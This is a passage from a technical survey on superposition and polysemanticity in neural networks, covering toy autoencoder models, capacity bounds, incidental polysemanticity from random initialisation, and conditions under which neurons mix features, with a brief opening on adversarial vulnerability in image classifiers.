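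They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and other work confirms that it isn't necessary. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study inputs that each contain one of several perpendicular features plus noise, with only two labels. They prove that gradient descent gives every neuron that supports a label an equal mixture of all that label's features. With k features in total, the network then withstands perturbations only about 1/√k as large as a network with separate features could. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also have perpendicular features and fail under attack.

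The failed attacks on the uncompressed network are consistent with this because the two papers define an attack differently. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct class from the perturbed input and count an attack only if that class stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li's attack would not count under this rule. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the label direction changes the sum c_1z_1 + … + c_dz_d, normally around 1, by about 10, so the recomputed label flips. Allen-Zhu and Li keep the original label, which is reasonable if a trace of 0.001 is too faint to count as a feature, since an active feature in their data has a strength of at least 0.19.

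### What would tell the accounts apart

The accounts disagree most clearly about what adversarial training changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the one pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained one.

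The true features in ResNet-18 image classifiers are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Purification might also improve reconstruction, but only if the mixtures in real networks are much larger than k/d, because mixtures of size k/d barely affect activations on natural images. Attacked images activated more autoencoder units than clean ones, up to 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers. This increase supports the prediction of both accounts that attacks are dense, so it does not favor either one.

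*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. On artificial data with features designated in advance as robust or fragile, adversarial training dropped exactly the fragile ones. This result contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's general claim that adversarial training does not remove fragile features. It does not contradict their theorem, which uses data where all features are equally useful and none is fragile by design, so training has no fragile features to drop.

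Comparing weights before and after adversarial training could help distinguish the explanations. If adversarial training mainly purifies neurons, it should subtract roughly the same direction from every neuron, or the same few directions when there are several classes. If it mainly reduces superposition, the change to each neuron should depend on which features overlap with its own, and some features should disappear from the layer altogether. The clearest test would use artificial data with known robust and fragile features, and vary the number of dimensions from below the number of features to above it. Superposition could not explain any vulnerability that remained once every feature had its own dimension.

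## What happens when there are more features than neurons?

A layer with fewer neurons than features cannot give every feature its own neuron. Training can either leave some features out or have several share the available dimensions, which makes them interfere with each other. The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, is enough to show when sharing is better than leaving a feature out.

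### Two features in one dimension

Each of the two features is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The network can pass on only one number, h, and must reconstruct both strengths from it. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the two features.

The network could keep feature 1 and drop feature 2 by setting h = z_1. It then reconstructs feature 1 perfectly. Its best constant prediction for feature 2 is p, which gives an expected loss of p(1 − p).

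Alternatively, the network could store the features in opposite directions, with h = z_1 − z_2, and read them out as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is present, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is present, h is −1 and the readouts are 0 and 1. Both results are correct. The readouts fail only when both features are present, because the strengths cancel and both readouts are 0. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected squared error from sharing is 2p².

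Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when 2p² is less than p(1 − p), or when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 with dropping a feature. At p = 0.01, the losses are 0.0002 and 0.0099, so the ratio between them grows from 4.5 to about 50.

Sharing is better than dropping a feature only because of the ReLUs. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Its total error is therefore p(1 − p), the same as the error from dropping one feature.

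The crossing point of 1/3 depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues have the network output zero for the dropped feature, which gives a loss of p and moves the crossing to 1/2. A small positive bias on the shared readouts also moves it to 1/2, because h = 0 occasionally means that both features are present. With the best bias and weights, sharing has the lower loss at every p below 1/2, although at p = 0.1 these adjustments reduce sharing's loss only from 0.02 to about 0.0198.

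### From one dimension to many

Elhage and colleagues trained larger networks of the same kind. Each network compresses a vector z of D feature strengths into m hidden dimensions, h = Wz, and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWz + b). The network stores feature i along the direction W_i, the i-th column of W. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, and otherwise its strength is uniform between 0 and 1. The loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance.

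Without the ReLU, the network always stored the m most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were frequent. As features became rarer, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in opposite pairs like the one above, and the most important ones followed as sparsity increased further. The pattern was similar for 20 features in 5 dimensions and for 80 features in 20.

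To explain the role of sparsity, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features active at once. When features are very rare, inputs with a single active feature account for nearly all of the loss. On such an input, the readout of an absent feature receives only its overlap with the active one. The ReLU removes this interference if the overlap is negative, and a slightly negative bias can remove it if the overlap is small and positive. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have cosines of −1/2, so the network can reconstruct any one of the three features exactly. Reconstruction can fail when several features are active. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and no readout can distinguish the input from an empty one.

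The importance of a feature also affects whether it shares a dimension. In the two-feature example, suppose that errors on feature 2 count v times as much as errors on feature 1. The weighted error is then (1 + v)p² for sharing, vp(1 − p) for dropping feature 2, and p(1 − p) for dropping feature 1. At p = 0.1, sharing gives the lowest error for any v between 1/8 and 8. At p = 0.01, the range is 1/98 to 98. Outside the range, the more important feature gets the dimension to itself.

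Elhage and colleagues mapped these three outcomes by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The boundaries between outcomes were sharp, which they call a phase change. The loss for each arrangement varies smoothly, but at a boundary a different arrangement starts to have the lowest loss, so the best weights can jump.

Tom McGrath, in a comment published alongside the work, solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly for networks without a bias. He found a further solution when both features are frequent and important, in which both have a weight of about 1/√2. The network then represents only their sum, so the two features cannot be distinguished. With on/off features, estimating each one as half the sum gives a loss of p(1 − p). This is lower than the loss from dropping a feature, which is p without a bias, and when p is above 1/3 it is also lower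 than the loss from giving the features opposite directions. McGrath also found settings in which the loss has two minima and training is more likely to reach the worse one, so a network does not always learn the arrangement with the lowest loss.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many equally important features, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues described these with a number for each feature that measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

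C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

where the sum over j includes i itself. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, the sum equals |W_i|⁴ and C_i is 1. In an opposite pair of equal length, the partner contributes as much to the sum as the feature does, so C_i is 1/2.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
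| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at these fractions. Each network divided its hidden space into small blocks at right angles to each other, with one shape in each block, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its block. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. During training, features jumped from one share to another, and when they jumped, the loss fell suddenly.

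The shapes depend on the features being alike. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. They suspect that the regular geometry is partly peculiar to these small networks. They are more confident that larger networks also show superposition and have both pure and mixed neurons.

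### Which neurons become mixed

None of these experiments can show whether individual neurons are mixed, because the hidden layer is linear. As with the word embeddings described earlier, rotating that layer does not change the output. One rotation might place each opposite pair of features on its own hidden unit, and another might spread every feature over all the units.

Elhage and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes it meaningful to ask what each one represents. They used 10 features of decreasing importance and 5 neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were frequent, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons represented two features, and at still higher sparsity, more than two. At intermediate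 levels, the same network contained both single-feature and mixed neurons.

This network does not need its hidden ReLU, since its task is only to copy the input. When the hidden layer had a bias, training raised every neuron's input until the ReLU had no effect, and the layer was effectively linear again. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by training the network to compute the absolute value of each feature instead, with strengths between −1 and 1. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). With 3 features and 6 neurons, training produced exactly this solution.

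The next experiment trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons. When features were frequent, each neuron again represented a single feature and the network left most features out, so a shortage of neurons alone did not cause mixing. When features were rare enough, neurons mixed them. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons still represented one feature while a few mixed a large number, and the single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features.

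Many neurons also had the weight pattern mentioned earlier, with one large weight and several small ones. Nearly all of their strongest activations come from the main feature, so an investigator who looked only at those activations would mistake them for pure neurons.

One trained network shared neurons between features asymmetrically. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature 1 and −1/2 for feature 2, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If z_1 = 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the first answer but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If z_2 = −1, the activation is 1/2, which correctly adds 1 to the second answer and wrongly adds only 1/4 to the first. Nearly all of the interference is therefore in the second answer. Another neuron cancels it by strongly inhibiting that answer whenever z_1 is positive, so the two neurons can't be understood separately. The final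 ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

### Dividing up the dimensions

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat the available dimensions as a limited resource divided among the features. They call feature i's share its capacity, C_i, and prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most m, the number of dimensions.

The proof uses the table of overlaps, WᵀW, whose row i lists how strongly each feature affects the readout of feature i. If we scale that row to length one, C_i is the square of its ith entry. W has only m rows, so all D rows of the table lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The ith entry of a unit vector in this subspace cannot exceed the length of the ith axis's projection onto the subspace. The squares of these lengths over all D axes add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities cannot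 add up to more than m. A triangle reaches this limit for m = 2, since its three features have 2/3 of a dimension each.

Scherlis and colleagues then argue that in the best solution, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature with a partial share. If it would lower the loss more for feature 1 than for feature 2, moving some capacity from feature 2 to feature 1 would lower the total loss. This marginal gain may be larger for a feature with a whole dimension, because its share cannot exceed 1, and smaller for a feature with no capacity.

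When two features have equal marginal gains from capacity, sharing it between them is best only if returns diminish, meaning that each additional unit of capacity helps a feature less than the one before. If returns increase, giving more capacity to either feature is better than splitting it evenly. The best solution then gives whole dimensions to some features and none to the others.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a network that squares its hidden units and adds them up. Its target is v_1z_1² + … + v_Dz_D², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The strengths are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment K. With the best bias, the expected loss is

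(K − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

The first sum penalises the network for giving a feature's square the wrong weight. The second sum penalises overlaps, which make the output depend on products such as z_1z_2 that are not in the target. Rare features have a large K, so getting the weights of their squares right matters more than avoiding overlaps.

Returns diminish when K is above 3, the value for Gaussian strengths. At or below 3, the network can do no better than represent the m most important features and ignore the rest. If an active strength is always ±1/√p, as in the earlier table of fourth moments, K equals 1/p and sharing dimensions helps only when p is below 1/3. A high fourth moment also made single features stand out from mixtures in the data. Sparsity therefore makes the true features easier to find and, when there are too few dimensions, reduces the loss from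 mixing them.

Suppose there are 6 features and 3 neurons, with p = 0.1. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. By their formulas, the network does not represent the sixth feature if V is below about 0.32, gives it a whole dimension if V is above about 1.9, and gives it part of a dimension in between. If K is exactly 3, the sixth feature jumps from no dimension to a whole one at V = 1.

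How much more important a feature must be to get its own dimension depends on the network. In the squaring network, a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the others would get its own dimension at any sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues studied the autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, also with 6 features and 3 dimensions, and found that some features still shared dimensions when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

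Capacity does not change under rotation, so it describes how features share dimensions but not which neurons represent them. However, Scherlis and colleagues prove that any network that uses its whole capacity budget divides its features into blocks at right angles to one another, and the size of the blocks limits how close each neuron can come to representing a single feature. If every block contains just two features pointing in opposite directions, a suitable rotation gives each neuron only two features. The squaring network puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block, so its neurons mix many features whatever the rotation.

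### Features that occur together

These calculations assume that features are independent, but real features often are not. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to place features that never occur together in opposite directions, where they cannot interfere. If two features usually occur together, the network keeps them at right angles when it has room and places them side by side when it has less. With even less room, it merges them into a single direction, (M_1 + M_2)/√2 in this report's notation, and loses the difference between them.

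Interference between side-by-side features can reinforce the signal. Suppose two features always occur together at the same strength t, and the network stores both along the same direction, each with length 1/√2. Each readout then receives t/2 from its own feature and t/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value, t. Without the interference, each readout would be only t/2.

Weight decay favours this solution because it needs smaller weights. Storing the two features separately takes two directions of length 1, with a total squared length of 2, whereas the shared direction has a total of only 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* generalises this. A network that relies on its ReLUs to filter interference needs a total squared length of about 1 per feature. If the features are so strongly correlated that the data vary in only m directions, a total squared length of m is enough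 to reconstruct all of them. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between correlated features even when the layer has enough dimensions to separate them.

The experiments behind this result used word occurrences in Wikipedia text, which have realistic correlations and known features. Each of 10,000 common words was a feature, and an autoencoder of the same kind as before compressed the record of which words were present in a passage. With 200 hidden dimensions, related words such as verbs or sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

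In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "Christmas" lay near "December", so when a passage contained both words, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". A passage that mentioned every month did not make the network wrongly reconstruct "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancelled.

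For some words, the network depended on this help. It failed to reconstruct "Beatles" from a passage containing only that word, but on real passages it recovered more than half of the word's variance. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias stopped similar passages from producing the word when it was absent. A readout like this responds partly to its own feature and partly to the features that usually occur with it, so testing it on isolated features would be misleading.

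The networks used filtering as well as reinforcement. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU. The researchers do not yet have a theory of when each mechanism dominates. The hidden layer in these networks is linear, so the results concern directions rather than individual neurons.

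### All the overlaps at once

Capacity reduces each feature's overlaps to one number, so it doesn't show which features overlap with each other. *Spectral Superposition*, from February 2026, recovers the groups of overlapping features from the matrix F = WWᵀ. An eigenspace of F is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Two features can interfere only to the extent that they lie in the same eigenspace.

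The paper's example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. F stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2. For a direction of length one that lies in a single eigenspace, capacity is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so each feature in the triangle has the expected share of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2. You could find the groups by calculating the eigenspaces, even if the features were in a scrambled order.

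The main theorem is that if a network uses its whole capacity budget, every feature lies in exactly one eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions. The fit was less exact when features were very rare, and a few of these features spread over several eigenspaces.

Scherlis and colleagues had already derived the division into blocks. The spectral account adds a measure, computable for any weight matrix, of how far each feature departs from that division. The theorem guarantees separate groups of features only when a network uses its full capacity, and nobody has shown that large networks do this.

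### Computation, depth and features that are not directions

Most of these networks only have to reconstruct their input, whereas a layer in a real network computes something new. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing features can take far more space than storing them. The number of dimensions needed to store D on/off features grows like log D if only a fixed number are active at once. A network design of fixed depth and precision needs at least about √(D log D) neurons if it must be able to compute any chosen list of D features, each indicating whether two particular inputs are both present. Ignoring constants, a million features would take about 14 dimensions to store and 3,700 neurons to compute.

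It is also harder to show that training finds a way to compute with shared neurons. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which suggested that its neurons were shared between features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the set-up. A connection that bypassed the neurons had mixed the inputs slightly, which in effect added a linear mixture of other features to each target. Without the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

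Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and confirmed that a network trained on squared error serves half of the features and ignores the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many moderate ones. For example, an error of 1 on 50 features and none on another 50 gives about the same total squared error as an error of 0.71 on all 100, but the fourth powers add up to 50 in the first case and only about 25 in the second. Training with this loss found a shared solution, in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

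Features shared neurons in the absolute-value networks under squared error, so sharing does not always require the fourth-power loss. This may be because those networks had a ReLU on the output that could remove negative interference, while this network did not.

Depth adds a difficulty because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which layers that compute alternate with layers that clean up the accumulated interference. However, its weights were designed by hand rather than learned in training.

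All of the models also assume that each feature is a separate direction. A network can instead represent the locations of many cities with two numbers, latitude and longitude. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports such a case, in a network trained to give the compass direction from one city to another. A linear readout fitted to some of the 1,000 cities located the others accurately. Keeping only the coordinate directions removed over 90 per cent of the dimensions but reduced accuracy only from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22 per cent. Most of the network's performance therefore came from two values that fit easily into the available space, but someone who counted each city as a feature would find 1,000 overlapping directions and conclude that the network relied on superposition.

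## Why do neurons mix features when there are enough neurons for all of them?

A network with at least as many neurons as features could give every feature its own neuron, but training doesn't always produce this solution. Two features may by chance start out strongest on the same neuron and stay there. Features can also depend on one another in a way that gives a mixed neuron a lower loss than two separate ones, and then even the solution with the lowest loss contains mixtures.

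### Two features that start on the same neuron

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights alone can cause mixing, and call the result incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the model. It uses the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues without biases, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features (m ≥ D). The autoencoder reconstructs the feature strengths z as ReLU(WᵀWz). Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The training loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activations, which favours solutions where few neurons are active.

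Let W_i be the column of weights for feature i and W_ik its weight on neuron k. When only feature i is present, the hidden activations are simply the entries of W_i, so the loss is

Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ].

The first term pushes each column towards length 1, the second penalises features whose columns overlap positively, and the third shrinks all weights.

The first and third terms together leave each feature with a single neuron. The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the third, the penalty, shrinks every non-zero weight at the same constant rate. Ignoring constant factors, weights above λ/(1 − |W_i|²) grow and smaller ones shrink to zero. This cut-off rises as the column's length approaches 1, eliminating larger weights. The number of non-zero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², until one is left after a time of order 1/λ.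 Unlike the race described earlier, which was between features within a neuron, this competition is between neurons for a single feature, and the neuron with the largest starting weight usually wins.

The same neuron can win for two features. With m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair of features. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so with 1,000 neurons, about five pairs share a winning neuron on average.

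The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, the columns overlap positively, and the second term of the loss shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those in the previous section, and the network reconstructs each perfectly. The loss is then the same as if each feature had its own neuron, so gradient descent does not separate them.

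About half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives roughly D²/(4m) mixed neurons, or 2.5 in the example. In experiments with 256 features, the researchers varied the number of neurons from 256 to 4,096. The measured counts closely matched the formula's predictions, which fall from 64 mixed neurons in the narrowest network to 4 in the widest.

### Extra width and new starts

Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of mixed ones. With D features, a network needs more than D²/4 neurons to bring the expected number of mixed neurons below one. That is 2,500 neurons for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000. By the same arithmetic, two people in a group of 23 are likely to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. A shortage of dimensions, by contrast, ends once there are as many neurons as features.

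A new random start changes which features share a neuron, but not how many do on average. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about 8 per cent of starts should produce no mixed neurons, so one could retry until that happens. With 10,000 features and 100,000 neurons, the expected number of mixed neurons is 250, and a start with none would practically never occur.

*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests, but does not test, a possible way to repair mixed neurons after training. One would copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train further. The copies might then diverge until each represents one of the two features.

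### How far the result carries over

In this model, a shared neuron must be able to output negative numbers. A neuron with its own ReLU can't, so it cannot store two features with opposite signs. The researchers mention that sharing can also be harmless when two features never occur in the same context and the rest of the network uses the context to tell them apart.

The activation penalty is also uncommon in ordinary training. Something like it is necessary, because otherwise the hidden layer can rotate freely. But Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so the effect doesn't depend on this particular penalty.

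A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* makes the more serious objection that the features never occur together. An opposite pair fails only when both features are present, so training never penalises it. The commenter predicts that mixing would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

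A rough calculation suggests that once two features share a neuron, occasional co-occurrence would not separate them. Suppose that each feature is present independently with probability p. Giving one of the two a small weight ε on an unused neuron reduces the average squared error by about 2p²ε² but increases the penalty by λpε. The increase in the penalty is larger than the reduction in error for any ε below λ/(2p), so a small new weight shrinks back to zero. Separate neurons would have a lower loss, but gradient descent cannot reach them in small steps. Co-occurrence could still prevent some features from ending up on the same neuron earlier in training, when the weights are spread over many neurons.

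### Equally good solutions with different neurons

Several solutions can also have the same loss when a network has ReLU neurons and its features occur together. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the strengths of 512 features. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 input dimensions, so the feature directions overlapped even though there were more neurons than features. Each input contained eight features on average. They presented each feature alone at full strength and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response.

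Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another 5 had two. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the mixed neurons had positive ones. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that large learning rates lower the bias.

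Jermyn and colleagues then controlled the outcome by starting the biases near −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was no gradient to learn from. Weight decay slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire and learning started. Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. About 65 mixed neurons remained, roughly one for each input dimension, and together they made a linear adjustment to the output.

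In this setting, a penalty on activations made neurons more monosemantic, whereas in the model of Lecomte and colleagues it makes collisions permanent. This difference probably arises because the ReLUs prevent two features from sharing a neuron with opposite signs, and because sharing increases the loss more when each input has eight features. Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but the proportion of neurons that were monosemantic was highest at about one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised this proportion in the widest networks.

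When the network had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss, yet several networks still ended up mostly mixed, even with the negative starting biases. A higher learning rate or slower weight decay gave better results. In these cases, neurons mixed features because training failed to find the best solution.

### When a mixed neuron costs less

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, study when the best solution itself mixes features. They consider a linear autoencoder with more neurons than features, in which activations cannot be negative. If z contains the feature strengths and h the neurons' activations, the network must satisfy

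h = W_in z + b_in, z = W_out h + b_out, h ≥ 0.

Among networks that reconstruct z perfectly, the best one has the lowest energy, which is the average of |h|² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose two features have strengths between −1 and 1, with mean zero and no correlation. A neuron that carries feature 1 alone computes z_1 + b_1, and it needs a bias of b_1 = 1 to avoid negative activations. The same holds for feature 2. A mixed neuron computes z_1 + z_2 + b. The variances of z_1 and z_2 contribute the same amount of energy whether the features are mixed or separate, so they cancel in the comparison. The mixed neuron therefore uses less energy than the two separate ones if

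b² < b_1² + b_2².

The right-hand side is 2. If both features can be at −1 in the same input, the mixed neuron needs b = 2, and the penalty on its bias is 4. If the data contain no inputs near that corner and the lowest sum is −1.3, a bias of 1.3 is enough. The penalty is then 1.69, which is lower than the penalty for separate neurons. The two options have the same penalty when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

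A single mixed neuron cannot encode two numbers, so the network still needs other neurons. Dorrell and colleagues show that the network can save energy by moving a small part of each feature's encoding from the separate neurons to a mixed one. The penalty on weights is lowest when the features' encodings are perpendicular, as they are with separate neurons, so a small shift barely changes it. Whether mixing saves energy therefore depends on the activations, not on the value of λ.

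For any number of features, let z̄_j be the strength of feature j minus its average. Choose the sign of each feature so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. The best solution gives each neuron a single feature if and only if, for every mixture with weights w_1 to w_D,

(min w·z̄)² + Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j E[z̄_i z̄_j] > Σ_j w_j² (min z̄_j)².

The minima are taken over the whole dataset. The first term is the mixed neuron's squared bias, and the right-hand side is the sum of the separate neurons' squared biases. The middle term accounts for correlation. In the example, a covariance of −0.2 would subtract 0.4 from the left-hand side, so the mixed neuron would be favored as long as the lowest sum was above −1.55, rather than above −1.41.

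Checking every mixture is impossible, but a geometric test gives the same answer. Build a matrix F with the values (min z̄_j)² on its diagonal and the negated covariances −E[z̄_i z̄_j] everywhere else. The points y that satisfy yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Separate neurons are best if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the centred data, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point. In the two-feature example, F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. A full square of data contains the circle, so separate neurons are best. If the data stop at the line z_1 + z_2 = −1.3, which passes 0.92 from the centre, part of the circle lies outside the hull and mixing is best.

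Separate neurons are best if the data contain every combination of the features' extreme values, no matter how strongly the features are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues call this condition range independence. An earlier result by Whittington and colleagues covered only statistically independent features.

### Features that are present or absent

The condition is simpler for features with a strength of 0 or 1. A neuron that adds two such features needs no bias, because it outputs zero when both are absent. If the features are present in fractions p_1 and p_2 of the inputs, and both are present in a fraction q, the neuron's average squared activation is p_1 + p_2 + 2q. For two separate neurons, the total is p_1 + p_2. If the features are independent and each is present in 10 per cent of inputs, the total is 0.22 for the mixed neuron and 0.20 for the separate ones, so separate neurons are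 better.

Mutually exclusive features have q = 0 and lie exactly on the boundary, where the mixed neuron and the separate ones give the same loss apart from the penalty on weights. That penalty still favours separation, but it changes very little when the amount of mixing is small, so the starting weights can strongly influence the outcome. Lecomte and colleagues use inputs of this kind, with one feature at a time, and the shared and separate solutions also have the same loss in their model.

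Mixing is clearly better when one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose "animal" is present in 10 per cent of inputs and "dog" in 5 per cent, always together with "animal". Separate neurons give a sparsity penalty of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The network could instead use one neuron for "dog" and another that computes "animal" minus "dog", which fires for animals other than dogs. Each adds 0.05 to the penalty, for a total of 0.10, and the sum of their outputs recovers "animal". The second neuron mixes two features by the definition of alignment, although a person looking at its inputs might well describe it as a single concept.

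Sparse, non-negative features are therefore less prone to this kind of mixing than features that range from −1 to 1. Two such features are most often both absent, which puts both at their lowest value, so the data always contain the corner that was missing in the earlier example.

Co-occurrence discourages mixing in this model, but it can encourage mixing when a layer may use only a few active units per input. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that mixed units in sparse autoencoders result from features that often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in half of the inputs occur together in a quarter of them. On those inputs, representing both features with one unit instead of two leaves one fewer unit active. Dorrell and colleagues do not limit the number of active neurons. They penalise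 the square of each activation, so one neuron with an activation of 2 incurs twice the penalty of two neurons with activations of 1.

### Tests in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues first confirmed the theorem numerically. Removing a single data point from one dataset changed the best solution from neurons that each encode one feature to neurons that mix features. Across many datasets, the inequalities correctly predicted which solutions would be mixed, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

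They then trained non-linear networks on data with known features. In the simplest task, the input was a 9-by-9 grid of pixels, divided into nine regions, with one pixel switched on. The network had to output which region contained that pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within the region ("what"). It had 25 hidden ReLU neurons, and training penalised both activations and weights. When the two features were independent, the neurons split into one group for "what" and one for "where". Without the ReLUs and the penalties, the network solved the same task with neurons that responded to both features, so having enough neurons and independent features was not sufficient for the neurons to specialise.

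Dorrell and colleagues then made the features dependent in different ways. Removing combinations from one corner of the range caused much more mixing than duplicating inputs to create a correlation, even when the features were equally dependent statistically. Removing combinations along the diagonal had little effect. The same pattern appeared in networks that compressed and rebuilt three numerical features, and in a larger network trained on rendered images with six known features. The theory was less exact for these networks. In the "what" and "where" task, for instance, removing a single corner combination did not cause mixing, but removing more did.

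The theory also makes predictions about signals that change over time. For example, the waves cos(t) and cos(2t) never reach their lowest values together, because the second is at +1 whenever the first is at −1. Their sum never falls below −1.125, and the bias penalty is about 1.27 for a mixed neuron, compared with 2 for separate neurons. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, the sum comes arbitrarily close to −2, and separate neurons are better. In recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in at each time step, neurons mixed waves when one frequency was a multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational.

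The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't establish whether training finds it. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, so a rare combination of features counts as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues tested this assumption with data at the four corners of a square, with one corner making up only 1 per cent of inputs. With a strong penalty on reconstruction errors, the network learned separate neurons. With a weaker penalty, it mixed the features and made errors on the rare corner. In real data, a combination that is possible but very rare may therefore have the same effect as one that never occurs.

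The energy argument also depends on a direct penalty on activations, which ordinary networks rarely have, although they do have ReLUs and often weight decay. Range independence still guarantees separate neurons if the penalty uses any power of the activation above 1. If the penalty is on the absolute value, as in the model of Lecomte and colleagues, Dorrell and colleagues can show only that separate neurons are at least as good as mixed ones.

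### Mixed selectivity in the brain

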